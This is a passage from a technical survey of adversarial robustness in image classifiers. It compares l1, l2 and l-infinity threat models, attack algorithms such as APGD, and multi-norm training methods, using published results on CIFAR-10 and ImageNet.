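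Suppose there are 3,072 weak features, $\alpha$ is 2 and $p_0$ is 0.95. Then $\eta$ is 0.036 and the l-infinity radius is 0.072. One classifier could use only the strong feature, and another could add up the weak ones and take the sign of the sum:

| Accuracy | No attack | l-infinity | l1 | Average under the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% | 49.9% |

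The l-infinity attack is too small to flip the strong feature but can shift the average of every weak feature from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. The l1 attack can flip the strong feature by using its whole radius on it, but the same radius hardly changes the sum of 3,072 weak features.

A more complicated classifier cannot do better. Suppose the l1 attack flips the sign of the strong feature of an input from class $+1$, and the l-infinity attack adds $2\eta$ to each weak feature of an input from class $-1$. Both inputs now have a strong feature distributed as in class $-1$ and weak features distributed as in class $+1$, so a classifier answers $+1$ equally often in both cases. That answer is correct for the first input and wrong for the second, so the two error rates add up to 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the average error is at least 50%.

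The result depends on the radii. If the l-infinity radius in the example is only $\eta$, the sum of weak features keeps 50% accuracy under that attack, and its average rises to 74%. The data also differs from photographs because the features are independent, they have no minimum or maximum, and a single one carries most of the information about the label. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the result need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suspect that today's networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with these distributions. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier that is robust on natural images in both norms at the usual radii.

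The result is also less informative about l2. Every perturbation with an l1 norm of at most 2 has an l2 norm of at most 2, so the same bound holds for l-infinity and l2 at these radii. In the example, however, an l2 attack of that size also cuts the accuracy of the weak-feature classifier to 50%, so neither classifier is very robust in l2. Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier work on a trade-off between l-infinity and l2 for data spread over two concentric spheres.

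### What l1 and l-infinity guarantees imply for l2

A guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another, but guarantees in l1 and l-infinity together imply a guarantee for every norm in between. Croce and Hein (2019) calculated the size of this implied guarantee in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*.

Suppose a classifier is proven robust on an image at the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 in l1 and 8/255 in l-infinity. An adversarial example must then lie outside both balls, so the absolute changes to the pixel values add up to more than 12 and at least one exceeds 8/255. The l2 norm is smallest when one change is slightly larger than 8/255 and the rest of the total is spread evenly over all the other values. This minimum is about 0.22, so the classifier is guaranteed to be correct for any perturbation with a smaller l2 norm. That radius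 is about seven times the 0.031 that the l-infinity guarantee alone implies, but less than half the usual l2 radius.

For a linear classifier, the guarantee is much larger. If the margin is $m$, the l-infinity guarantee means that $\|w\|_1$ is at most $m/\epsilon_\infty$. The l1 guarantee limits the largest single weight to $m/\epsilon_1$, since an l1 attack does best by spending its radius on the value with the largest weight. The square of the l2 norm can't exceed the product of the l1 norm and the largest weight, so

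$$\|w\|_2 \le \frac{m}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{l2 distance to the boundary} = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2} \ge \sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}$$

With radii of 12 and 8/255, the l2 guarantee is 0.61, which exceeds the usual l2 radius of 0.5. Croce and Hein's exact formula gives the same value to two decimals. They find that in 3,072 dimensions, the guarantee for linear classifiers is up to 5.3 times the general one.

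Croce and Hein's method extends this larger guarantee to neural networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each. If the region around an image contains both balls, the larger guarantee applies. Croce and Hein therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes the region's borders and the decision boundary further from the image in both l1 and l-infinity distance. They report that the resulting networks were the first with proven, non-trivial robustness in every norm from l1 to l-infinity.

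The calculation needs a proof in both norms, and APGD results cannot take their place.

### APGD in l1

APGD needs larger changes to its algorithm for l1 than for l2, mainly because pixel values are bounded. An l1 radius of 12 would let an attack change one pixel value by 12, but the pixel range allows a change of at most 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) redesigns both the step and the projection to account for this limit.

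If pixel values had no limits, the best l1 step on a linear loss would put the whole radius on the value with the steepest gradient. Because pixel values must stay within their range, the best step moves that value as far as it can go, then the next steepest, and so on until it has used up the radius. If the pixel values are random, each can move by 0.5 on average, so a radius of 12 covers about 24 of the 3,072 values. Steps this sparse would make slow progress in a run of 100 iterations. SLIDE, an earlier l1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, moves a fixed share of the values at each step, 1% by default.

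APGD adapts that share during the run. It starts with the 20% of values that have the largest gradient entries, about 614 on CIFAR-10, and moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. After every 4% of the iterations, it counts how many values the best perturbation so far has changed, then moves two thirds as many in each of the next steps.

The step size starts at the radius and also depends on the number of values to move. If this number has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, APGD divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the radius. If it has fallen by more, APGD sets the step size back to the radius and restarts from the best point. The step size can therefore grow again, unlike in l-infinity and l2.

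Earlier l1 attacks projected each new point onto the l1 ball and then clipped it to the pixel range, which can leave part of the radius unused. Suppose the radius is 0.5, two pixels start at 0.9 and 0.3, and a step would raise them by 0.5 and 0.6. Projection onto the l1 ball subtracts 0.3 from each change, leaving 0.2 and 0.3. The first pixel has room for only 0.1, so clipping reduces the total change to 0.4. The exact projection onto the intersection of the l1 ball and the pixel range gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the full radius and are closer to the intended step. Croce and Hein show that computing it takes essentially the same time as projecting onto the l1 ball alone.

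In l-infinity, the perturbation bound and the pixel range each limit every value separately. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that applying the two limits one after the other gives the exact projection in this case. In l2, doing so does not always give the closest allowed image.

The points with the highest loss tend to lie on edges and other low-dimensional faces of the l1 ball, which are hard to reach from inside it. The stronger version of the attack therefore starts with a larger ball. It spends 30% of the iterations at three times the allowed radius, 30% at twice that radius and the last 40% at the allowed radius. Each time it switches, it projects onto the smaller ball. Only images from the last phase count as adversarial examples, since earlier ones may lie outside the allowed radius.

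Croce and Hein compared this version, using the cross-entropy loss, with SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, running each attack for 100 iterations. Robust accuracy was lower under APGD on 11 of them, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points, with a median of 5.3. The exception was the network by Xiao and colleagues, whose gradients are unreliable for l-infinity attacks too. Its robust accuracy was 41.4% under APGD, 33.3% under SLIDE and 20.2% under an l1 version of Square Attack.

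The form of the attack also affects training. Croce and Hein found that networks trained with ordinary l1 PGD often learned to resist only that attack's perturbations. They suspect that these perturbations all change a similar number of pixel values, so training never covers the rest of the ball. They trained a network with ten steps of the single-radius l1 APGD. It kept 60.3% accuracy at radius 12 under an l1 version of AutoAttack, while the best of the other networks kept 51.9%. Five other attacks combined reduced their network's accuracy to 59.7%, and Croce and Hein suggest that it had slightly overfitted to APGD.

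### Letting experts choose the radii

Matching radii across norms by equal volume works poorly, and conventional radii exist only for well-studied datasets. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) instead used human judgment to choose radii. They attacked four classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, using 40 by 50 pixel greyscale images. They printed the adversarial examples at six perturbation sizes per attack, and six US election security experts chose the size at which the noise was still imperceptible. The table gives the range of the experts' choices for the three APGD attacks.

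| Classifier under attack | l-infinity, in units of 1/255 | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT, a transformer | 4 to 8 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| ResNet-20 | 16 to 32 | 8 to 20 | 2 to 4 |
| VGG-16 | 8 to 32 | 4 to 20 | 2 to 4 |
| Linear classifier | 8 to 16 | 8 to 20 | 1 to 5 |
| Most common choice overall | 16 | 20 | 2 |

Kamal and colleagues used the most common radii for all four classifiers, 16/255 for l-infinity and 2 for l2. Changing every pixel of these 2,000-pixel images by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 2.81. The l2 radius is 71% of that norm, compared with 29% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet. An l2 ball with the same volume as the l-infinity ball would have a radius of 1.36.

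The experts' choices depended heavily on which classifier the attack targeted. For CaiT, no expert chose more than 8/255 in l-infinity or 4 in l1, but the study attacked it at 16/255 and 20, so by the experts' judgement those perturbations were probably visible. A norm measures a perturbation's size but not its pattern, which depends on the classifier's gradients, and some patterns are easier to see on a white ballot than others.

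The most common choice was also never a majority, with 10 or 11 of the 24 answers in each norm. Kamal and colleagues defend it as cautious because the average choice was higher, but in l1 the average was 12.25, well below 20. The available sizes were also coarse. In l1, the experts could not choose anything between 20 and 200.

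## How well robustness carries over to another norm or radius

A network with l-infinity robustness usually has some l2 robustness too, but the amount varies by network. The broadest data come from Scionis and colleagues, who attacked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each, in l-infinity, l2, l1 and l0 (which counts how many pixel values change). Of the 30 networks, 22 had been trained against l-infinity attacks only.

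### The same architecture trained in two norms

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli published two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-18. They trained one against l-infinity attacks and the other against l2 attacks. AutoAttack left these robust accuracies:

| Training norm | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| l2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |

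Each network is more robust than the other in its own training norm, by 13.5 points in l-infinity and 11.4 in l2, but much of the robustness carries over. The l-infinity-trained network reaches 85% of the other's l2 accuracy, and the l2-trained network reaches 77% of the other's l-infinity accuracy. Two networks by Engstrom and colleagues show a similar pattern. Their l-infinity-trained network has 51.0% accuracy in l-infinity and 59.3% in l2, while their l2-trained network has 29.6% and 70.3%.

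Much less robustness carries over from l-infinity to l1. The 11 l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks scored between 4.7% and 16.5% in l1, while the four l2-trained ones scored between 26.2% and 43.1%. The 11 exclude a network by Stutz and colleagues that relies on a detector and scores zero everywhere.

The l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 scores 8.1 points higher in l2 than in l-infinity, but this gap depends on the l2 radius, so it doesn't show that the model resists l2 attacks better than the attacks it trained on. The l2 score would equal the clean accuracy at a radius of zero and fall to zero at a large enough radius. At some radius in between, it would match the l-infinity score of 57.6%, and a benchmark with a slightly larger radius than that would have shown a loss instead of a gain. The usual l2 radius of 0.5 is fairly mild, at 29% of the l2 norm of a full l-infinity perturbation.

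Scores in two norms are therefore useful only for comparing networks, as the columns of the table do. An average over norms also depends on the chosen radii. *Auto-ART* reports that ten RobustBench models scored 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than in l-infinity alone, but smaller l1 and l2 radii would shrink or reverse that gap.

### Rankings in l-infinity and l2

Among the 11 l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks, AutoAttack scores in l-infinity and l2 have a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Including the four l2-trained networks lowers the correlation to about −0.2, because those four are near the top in l2 but below all the others in l-infinity. An l-infinity leaderboard is therefore a fair guide to l2 robustness only among networks with the same kind of training.

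Even some l-infinity-trained networks rank very differently in the two norms. The networks by Cui et al. and Wang et al. tie for first in l-infinity, at 67.8%, and rank fifth and fourth in l2. The stronger of two networks by Gowal et al. ranks third in l-infinity, at 66.5%, but 13th in l2, at 64.2%. On an index covering all radii, described below, it ranks first of the 20 in l-infinity and 16th in l2.

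Ranks exaggerate some of these differences. The networks ranked 9th to 13th in l2 all score between 64.2% and 65.8%, a range of only 16 images out of 1,000.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) found much closer agreement. For 42 image encoders, the l2 and l-infinity versions of its robustness measure had a rank correlation of 0.972. But the radii were tiny: 0.25 in l2 and 0.375/255 in l-infinity, where the usual ImageNet radius is more than ten times larger. Over such small distances a network behaves almost like a linear classifier, so the two norms rank networks similarly if the networks' gradients are spread over the pixels to about the same degree. Adversarial training in one norm probably changes that spread.

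The measure also appears to come from attacks with only ten steps. On the paper's baseline vision transformer, a related score fell from 60.2% after 10 steps to 5.9% after 500, so the agreement may be due more to the short attacks than to robustness.

### Why some ImageNet networks collapse in l2

All ten ImageNet networks had l-infinity training. Their l2 scores at a radius of 3 fall into two groups:

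| Network | AutoAttack, l-infinity, 4/255 | AutoAttack, l2, 3 | Ensemble with 12,000 queries, l2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong | 27.7% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Salman, weaker | 29.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Engstrom | 32.2% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Salman, stronger | 39.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Chen | 45.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Debenedetti | 46.0% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| Singh, first | 51.3% | 34.3% | 31.3% |
| Singh, second | 53.0% | 31.4% | 27.5% |
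| Singh, third | 53.8% | 31.6% | 27.4% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz | 53.9% | 20.3% | 15.5% |

The networks by Chen and by Debenedetti are less than a point apart in l-infinity and 21 points apart in l2.

The radius may be one reason for the low scores. The l2 test is harsher, relative to the l-infinity test, on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and a radius of 1.75 instead of 3 would match the CIFAR-10 ratio. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used a radius of 2, which is close to that. Two ResNets by Salman and colleagues had 18.9% and 22.1% robust accuracy at that radius, while the Salman networks in the table have about 2% at radius 3. The newer networks in the Singh paper mostly had between 45% and 56% at radius 2, compared with 20% to 34% for the upper group at radius 3. The two papers may not have tested the same networks, but the larger radius seems to lower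 both groups' accuracy by roughly 20 points.

The radius therefore explains much of why the scores are low, but it doesn't explain the gap between the groups or fully explain the contrast with CIFAR-10. At radius 2, Salman's ResNet-50 still scores 14 points lower in l2 than in l-infinity, whereas 10 of the 11 l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks score higher in l2.

Architecture makes a large difference. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and processes them with attention. The two have similar scores in l-infinity (35.5% and 36.6%), but at an l2 radius of 2 the ResNet scores 18.2% and the transformer 41.4%.

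Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, looked for the parts responsible. They changed a ResNet-50 piece by piece and gave every version the same short l-infinity training. One change was a "patchified" stem, a first layer that reads the image in separate patches instead of overlapping windows. Another replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function.

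| ResNet-50 version | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| GELU | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Patchified stem | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Both | 33.4% | 37.6% |

The new stem more than doubled the l2 score but barely changed the l-infinity score. Croce and Hein conjecture that reading separate patches acts like reducing the dimension. With fewer dimensions, the l2 and l-infinity norms of a perturbation can differ by less, so the two threat models become more alike.

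Later results do not fit well with the idea that separate patches improve l2 robustness. Singh and colleagues replaced the patchified stem of ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, with two layers of overlapping convolutions. Its l2 robustness should have fallen if that idea were right, but it rose from 28.9% to 40.2%. They leave open why it rose.

The training recipe matters as well, and its effect depends on the architecture. Singh and colleagues added improvements to the recipe one at a time, always with l-infinity attacks:

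| Recipe for ConvNeXt-T | Patch stem, l-infinity | Patch stem, l2 | Convolutional stem, l-infinity | Convolutional stem, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, light augmentation | 37.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| Initial weights from an ordinary trained network | 41.6% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| Heavy augmentation as well | 46.5% | 38.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 48.4% |

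Better initial weights alone close the l2 gap between the stems. Adding heavy augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and mixtures of two pictures) reopens the gap by helping one version and hurting the other. With a small vision transformer, better initial weights raised l-infinity accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered l2 accuracy by 1.0.

A training recipe that improves l-infinity robustness can reduce l2 robustness on the same architecture. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with the patch stem scores higher than Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T in l-infinity (48.6% versus 44.4%) but lower in l2 (38.0% versus 45.3%).

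The ten networks compared by Scionis and colleagues differ in both architecture and training recipe. The controlled experiments show that either could produce a gap of 10 to 20 points in l2, so we can't tell from these ten networks how much each contributed. Comparing ImageNet with CIFAR-10 is even harder, because the dataset, image size and relative radius all change together.

Image size creates a similar difficulty within a single dataset. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 or 288 pixels made Singh and colleagues' networks more robust in l-infinity. For l2, the evaluator also has to choose a radius for each image size. If the radius grows in proportion to the side length, from 2 at 224 pixels to 2.57 at 288, the average change per pixel stays the same and the gain in l2 robustness is marginal.

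### AutoAttack is looser in l2

A score in another norm is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it may be a looser one. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles' l2 scores on the 13 held-out networks were on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's. In l-infinity, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points.

AutoAttack is least reliable in l2 for networks whose l2 robustness has to carry over from another norm, and it overstates how much carries over. On the four l2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the two evaluations agree to within 0.1 points. On the 11 l-infinity-trained ones, AutoAttack's l2 scores are too high by at least 0.7 points on average, and on the ten ImageNet networks by at least 2.2. The largest drop is for the network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, from 20.3% to 15.5%, which means that AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for nearly a quarter of the images it counted as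 robust.

The algorithms are a likelier main reason than the number of queries. The smallest ensemble already lowered that network's score to 16.8% with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack uses nearly 10,000 on an image that survives. Of those 4,000 queries, 2,400 go to Alma and PDGD, two minimum-norm attacks that AutoAttack lacks. Scionis and colleagues did not isolate the cause, though, and their attacks also run for up to 500 steps instead of 100.

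The stronger attack changed the ImageNet scores more than the ranking. In l2, the same five networks remain the top five. Only the second and third swap places, and they are 0.2 points apart under AutoAttack.

### The 2019 dispute over l2 protection

An earlier disagreement also centred on a failed l2 attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) write in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that both Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES paper had reported that l-infinity training also protects against l2 attacks. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) write in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that TRADES won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge with a mean l2 perturbation distance 11.41% above the runner-up's.

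Li and colleagues repeated both kinds of l-infinity training on MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, and attacked the networks in l2 at a radius of 4. PGD seemed to confirm the earlier claim, but a new attack did not:

| Training, in l-infinity | l2 PGD | New l2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 91.7% | 3.2% |

At every step, the new attack makes copies of the current image with different Gaussian noise, computes the gradient at each copy, and moves along the average gradient. Li and colleagues call it a second-order attack. They argue that adversarial training leaves the loss almost flat around each image, so the ordinary gradient is close to zero and an attack needs the curvature to find where the loss rises.

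That argument works for a single noisy copy, but averaging over many copies cancels the curvature term, because noise in opposite directions is equally likely. This leaves the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over the area around the image. Such a gradient can lead an attack out of a flat area, which would explain the success just as well. In either case, the 92.8% came from gradient masking and was a very loose upper bound.

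The l2 radius of 4 is large for MNIST, at 48% of the l2 norm of a full l-infinity perturbation. Li and colleagues anticipated this objection and also tried a radius of 2, where accuracy was 41.04%, apparently on the TRADES network. The protection therefore looks absent at a radius of 4 but only weak at 2. They saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10. They suggest that its higher dimension keeps training from reaching such a flat loss, but did not test this.

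Araujo and colleagues did find a loss on CIFAR-10, with ordinary PGD at radii of 0.03 in l-infinity and 0.8 in l2:

| Training | l-infinity PGD | l2 PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| l-infinity | 43% | 37% |
| l2 | 37% | 52% |

Under l2 attack, the l-infinity-trained network reaches 71% of the accuracy of the l2-trained network, while an undefended network has zero accuracy. The paper concludes that defences in one norm are inadequate against attacks in the other, which is a stronger conclusion than these figures support.

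Araujo and colleagues also report 0% accuracy for the same kind of network under Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack, but a true accuracy of zero at 0.8 is unlikely. In the later data, the 11 l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks keep between 58% and 70% accuracy at 0.5, even under the strongest ensemble. Araujo and colleagues place all the attack's adversarial examples inside the l2 ball, which would make the 37% meaningless and the result much worse for l-infinity training. However, a minimum-norm attack nearly always succeeds at some distance, so the 0% is weak evidence unless someone has checked each perturbation against the radius.

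On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training gives real protection against l2 attacks, as first claimed, but less than l2 training does, as argued in the replies.

### Changing the radius within one norm

Robustness at one radius also only partly indicates robustness at another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) therefore proposed using the whole robustness curve, one for each norm. In one of its linear classifier examples, the l1, l2 and l-infinity curves are identical. This happens when a classifier uses a single feature, because the shortest way across the decision boundary then changes only that feature. A change to one value has the same size in all three norms.

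Singh and colleagues measured enough radii to sketch a curve for a larger ConvNeXt that they had trained at an l-infinity radius of 4/255:

| Radius | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

This network loses a little under half its robust accuracy when the training radius doubles. The small Fashion-MNIST network mentioned earlier lost almost nine tenths, so no general rule converts a score at one radius into a score at another.

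Singh and colleagues then trained a network of this type for 25 more epochs at a radius of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 71.7%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 33.2%. The first network is 4.2 points more accurate without an attack and 2.8 points less accurate at 8/255, so their accuracy curves cross between those radii. A difference in training radius alone can therefore change which of two networks looks more robust at a given test radius.

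Robustness curves often cross, so the ranking of classifiers can depend on the radius. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) ranked five CIFAR-10 classifiers at three radii and got different orders, because the curves crossed several times in both l-infinity and l2. Scionis and colleagues found the same on a larger scale when they ranked networks with AutoAttack at ten radii. In l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. In l-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

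These changes in rank matter more near a radius that someone cares about than at the extremes. At very small radii the order mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very large ones it depends on the few images still classified correctly under attack. At an l2 radius of 0.5, Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 71.1% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for a network that Maini and colleagues trained in three norms. Maini's network overtakes it at larger radii.

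In the l-infinity norm, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of networks that changes order beyond the reference radius, the ImageNet networks by Chen and Rodríguez-Muñoz. Gowal's and Cui's CIFAR-10 networks may be another. Gowal's is slightly less robust at 8/255, but the area under its curve is nearly 5% larger, so the two curves also cross beyond 8/255 unless Gowal's network has a wide lead at small radii.

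### How minimum-norm APGD traces a curve

Ordinary APGD needs a separate run for each radius, and the results can contradict each other. A run at 8/255 may fail on an image that a run at 6/255 broke, even though the smaller perturbation is also allowed at 8/255. An evaluator who plots robust accuracy against radius from these runs should count every success at all larger radii too.

Scionis and colleagues' minimum-norm version avoids this by adjusting the radius within a single run:

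1. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary as if the boundary were flat, as FAB does, and uses this as the initial radius.
2. It takes an APGD step and projects the result into the current radius.
3. If the new image is adversarial, it moves the radius down towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise it increases the radius.
4. It scales the step size by the same factor as the radius, and makes the changes in radius smaller as the run goes on.
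5. When a checkpoint calls for a smaller step, it halves the step size and continues from the smallest adversarial example, where ordinary APGD would return to the point with the highest loss.

The run gives one distance per image, and these distances determine the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 in units of 1/255, where 0 means the network misclassifies the original image. Robust accuracy is the share of images with a distance above the radius, so it is 80% at radius 2, 60% at 4, 40% at 8 and zero from 14 on. Each distance is at least as large as the true minimum, so the whole curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

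### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues rank networks without choosing a radius by reducing each network's curve to a single number, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For every image, they take the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves. These distances define the curve of a hypothetical best defence, called the defence frontier. A network's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

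Here are two invented networks and four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Network B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 83% |
| Frontier | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.725 | |

The example uses averages instead of areas because the two are equal. An image with a distance of 0.6 adds its share to the curve at every radius up to 0.6 and nothing after that. Ranking networks by DOI therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the average size of the smallest perturbations found. Scionis and colleagues caution that the index is relative to the pool. Adding a network can change the others' values but not their order, because it can only change the frontier, which is the same for every network.

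An average can hide a lot. Network B has the higher index, yet it misclassifies one original image and keeps only 50% accuracy at a radius of 0.3, where A keeps 75%. B's advantage comes entirely from two images that are very hard to attack. Among the real CIFAR-10 networks, the index reorders the l2 results considerably:

| Network | Training norm | Accuracy at l2 radius 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | DOI in l2 | Rank by DOI |
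|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | l2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Wang | l-infinity | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| Cui | l-infinity | 70.1% | 6 | 58.3% | 9 |
| Gowal | l-infinity | 62.7% | 13 | 54.2% | 16 |
| Jiang | l1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l-infinity | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

All figures come from the ensemble with 12,000 queries. Jiang's network climbs from 14th place to third because it withstands large perturbations unusually well. For perturbations of up to 0.5, Wang's network is still better by 8 points.

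The index doesn't make norms comparable either. Rade's l-infinity-trained network has a DOI of 70.7% in l-infinity and 56.4% in l2, but each percentage is a share of a different frontier, and each frontier depends on which networks are in the pool.

The ensembles behind the index use only gradient attacks, so a network that masks its gradients can get an undeservedly high value. The only upper limit on the radius is the point where every network in the pool fails on every image, so a network also gets a higher value for keeping the same label under perturbations that may be large enough to change what the picture shows.

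## Measuring and training for several threat models at once

A classifier's separate scores in l-infinity and l2 do not tell an evaluator whether the same images survive both attacks. Union accuracy does. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation allowed by any of several threat models, here usually balls in l-infinity, l2 and l1:

$$\text{union accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in B_\infty \cup B_2 \cup B_1 \,\big]$$

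Suppose 60 of 100 images survive an l-infinity attack and 65 survive an l2 attack. The number that survives both can be anything from 25 to 60. It is 60 if every image that survives the l-infinity attack also survives the l2 attack, and 25 if no image fails both, because 40 images then fail one and a different 35 fail the other. Clean accuracy narrows the range. If the classifier mislabels 20 of the images without any attack, those 20 count as failures in both norms, so at least 45 images survive both. The average of the two scores is 62.5% across the whole range, so it doesn't determine how many images survive both attacks.

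An evaluator therefore has to record which attacks succeeded on each image. If only the union accuracy is needed, the evaluator can save queries by testing each norm only on the images that survived the previous ones, but the later norms then have no scores on the full test set. Union accuracy measured with attacks is again an upper bound on the true value, and it cannot exceed the lowest single-norm score.

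On real networks, the sets of images that survive each attack overlap a lot. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity attacks at 4/255 and l1 attacks at about 7.8. Its average accuracy under the two attacks was 64.1% and its union accuracy was 61.1%, so 6% of the images survived exactly one attack and about 33% survived neither. They suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the perturbation.

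### Average, worst case and a mixed attack

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several norms in two ways. Both run one attack per norm on each training image. The average method (AVG) then trains on all the perturbed images, while the worst-case method (MAX) trains only on the one with the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{AVG}} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}} \max_{\delta \in B_p} L(x + \delta, y) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{MAX}} = \max_{p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}} \; \max_{\delta \in B_p} L(x + \delta, y)$$

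If the attacks reach losses of 1.9 in l-infinity, 0.7 in l2 and 1.2 in l1, AVG trains on their mean, 1.27. MAX trains on the largest, 1.9, and so targets union accuracy directly.

The 61.1% above came from MAX, and AVG reached 59.4%. Separate networks, each trained on one attack, reached 71.0% in l-infinity and 66.2% in l1, so a single network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2% if there were no trade-off. Both multi-norm networks had 100% training accuracy, which suggests that they fit the training data but generalised poorly.

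Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one, multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient once, at the current perturbation.
2. Make one candidate per norm: a sign step for l-infinity, a normalised gradient step for l2, and a step on several of the steepest pixels for l1. Project each candidate into its own ball.
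3. Compute the loss of all three and continue from the highest.

The perturbation can switch norms partway through, but some switches shrink it considerably. A full l-infinity perturbation on CIFAR-10 has an l2 norm of 1.74, so projecting it into an l2 ball of radius 0.5 reduces every change by about 70%.

Maini and colleagues measured a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. The MSD network's accuracy was 81.1% on clean images, 48.0% under l-infinity attacks, 64.3% under l2 attacks and 53.0% under l1 attacks.

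### The methods compared

MSD's large lead over MAX did not last. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with each method, at the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. SAT, by Madaan and colleagues, draws one of the three norms at random for each batch, and E-AT is Croce and Hein's own method. The table adds RAMP, a later method by Jiang and Singh.

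| Training | Union | Average | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 6.3% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 84.0% |
| l2 only | 20.9% | 40.5% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 88.9% |
| l1 only | 22.1% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 85.9% |
| SAT | 40.4% | 54.2% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| AVG | 40.1% | 53.8% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 84.6% |
| MAX | 44.0% | 53.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 80.4% |
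| MSD | 43.9% | 53.4% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 81.1% |
| E-AT | 42.4% | 54.2% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| RAMP | 44.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 81.2% |

MAX and MSD perform equally well here, possibly because this MAX network was trained with a better l1 attack. Maini's MAX network had only 39.4% accuracy in l1, nine points lower than this one.

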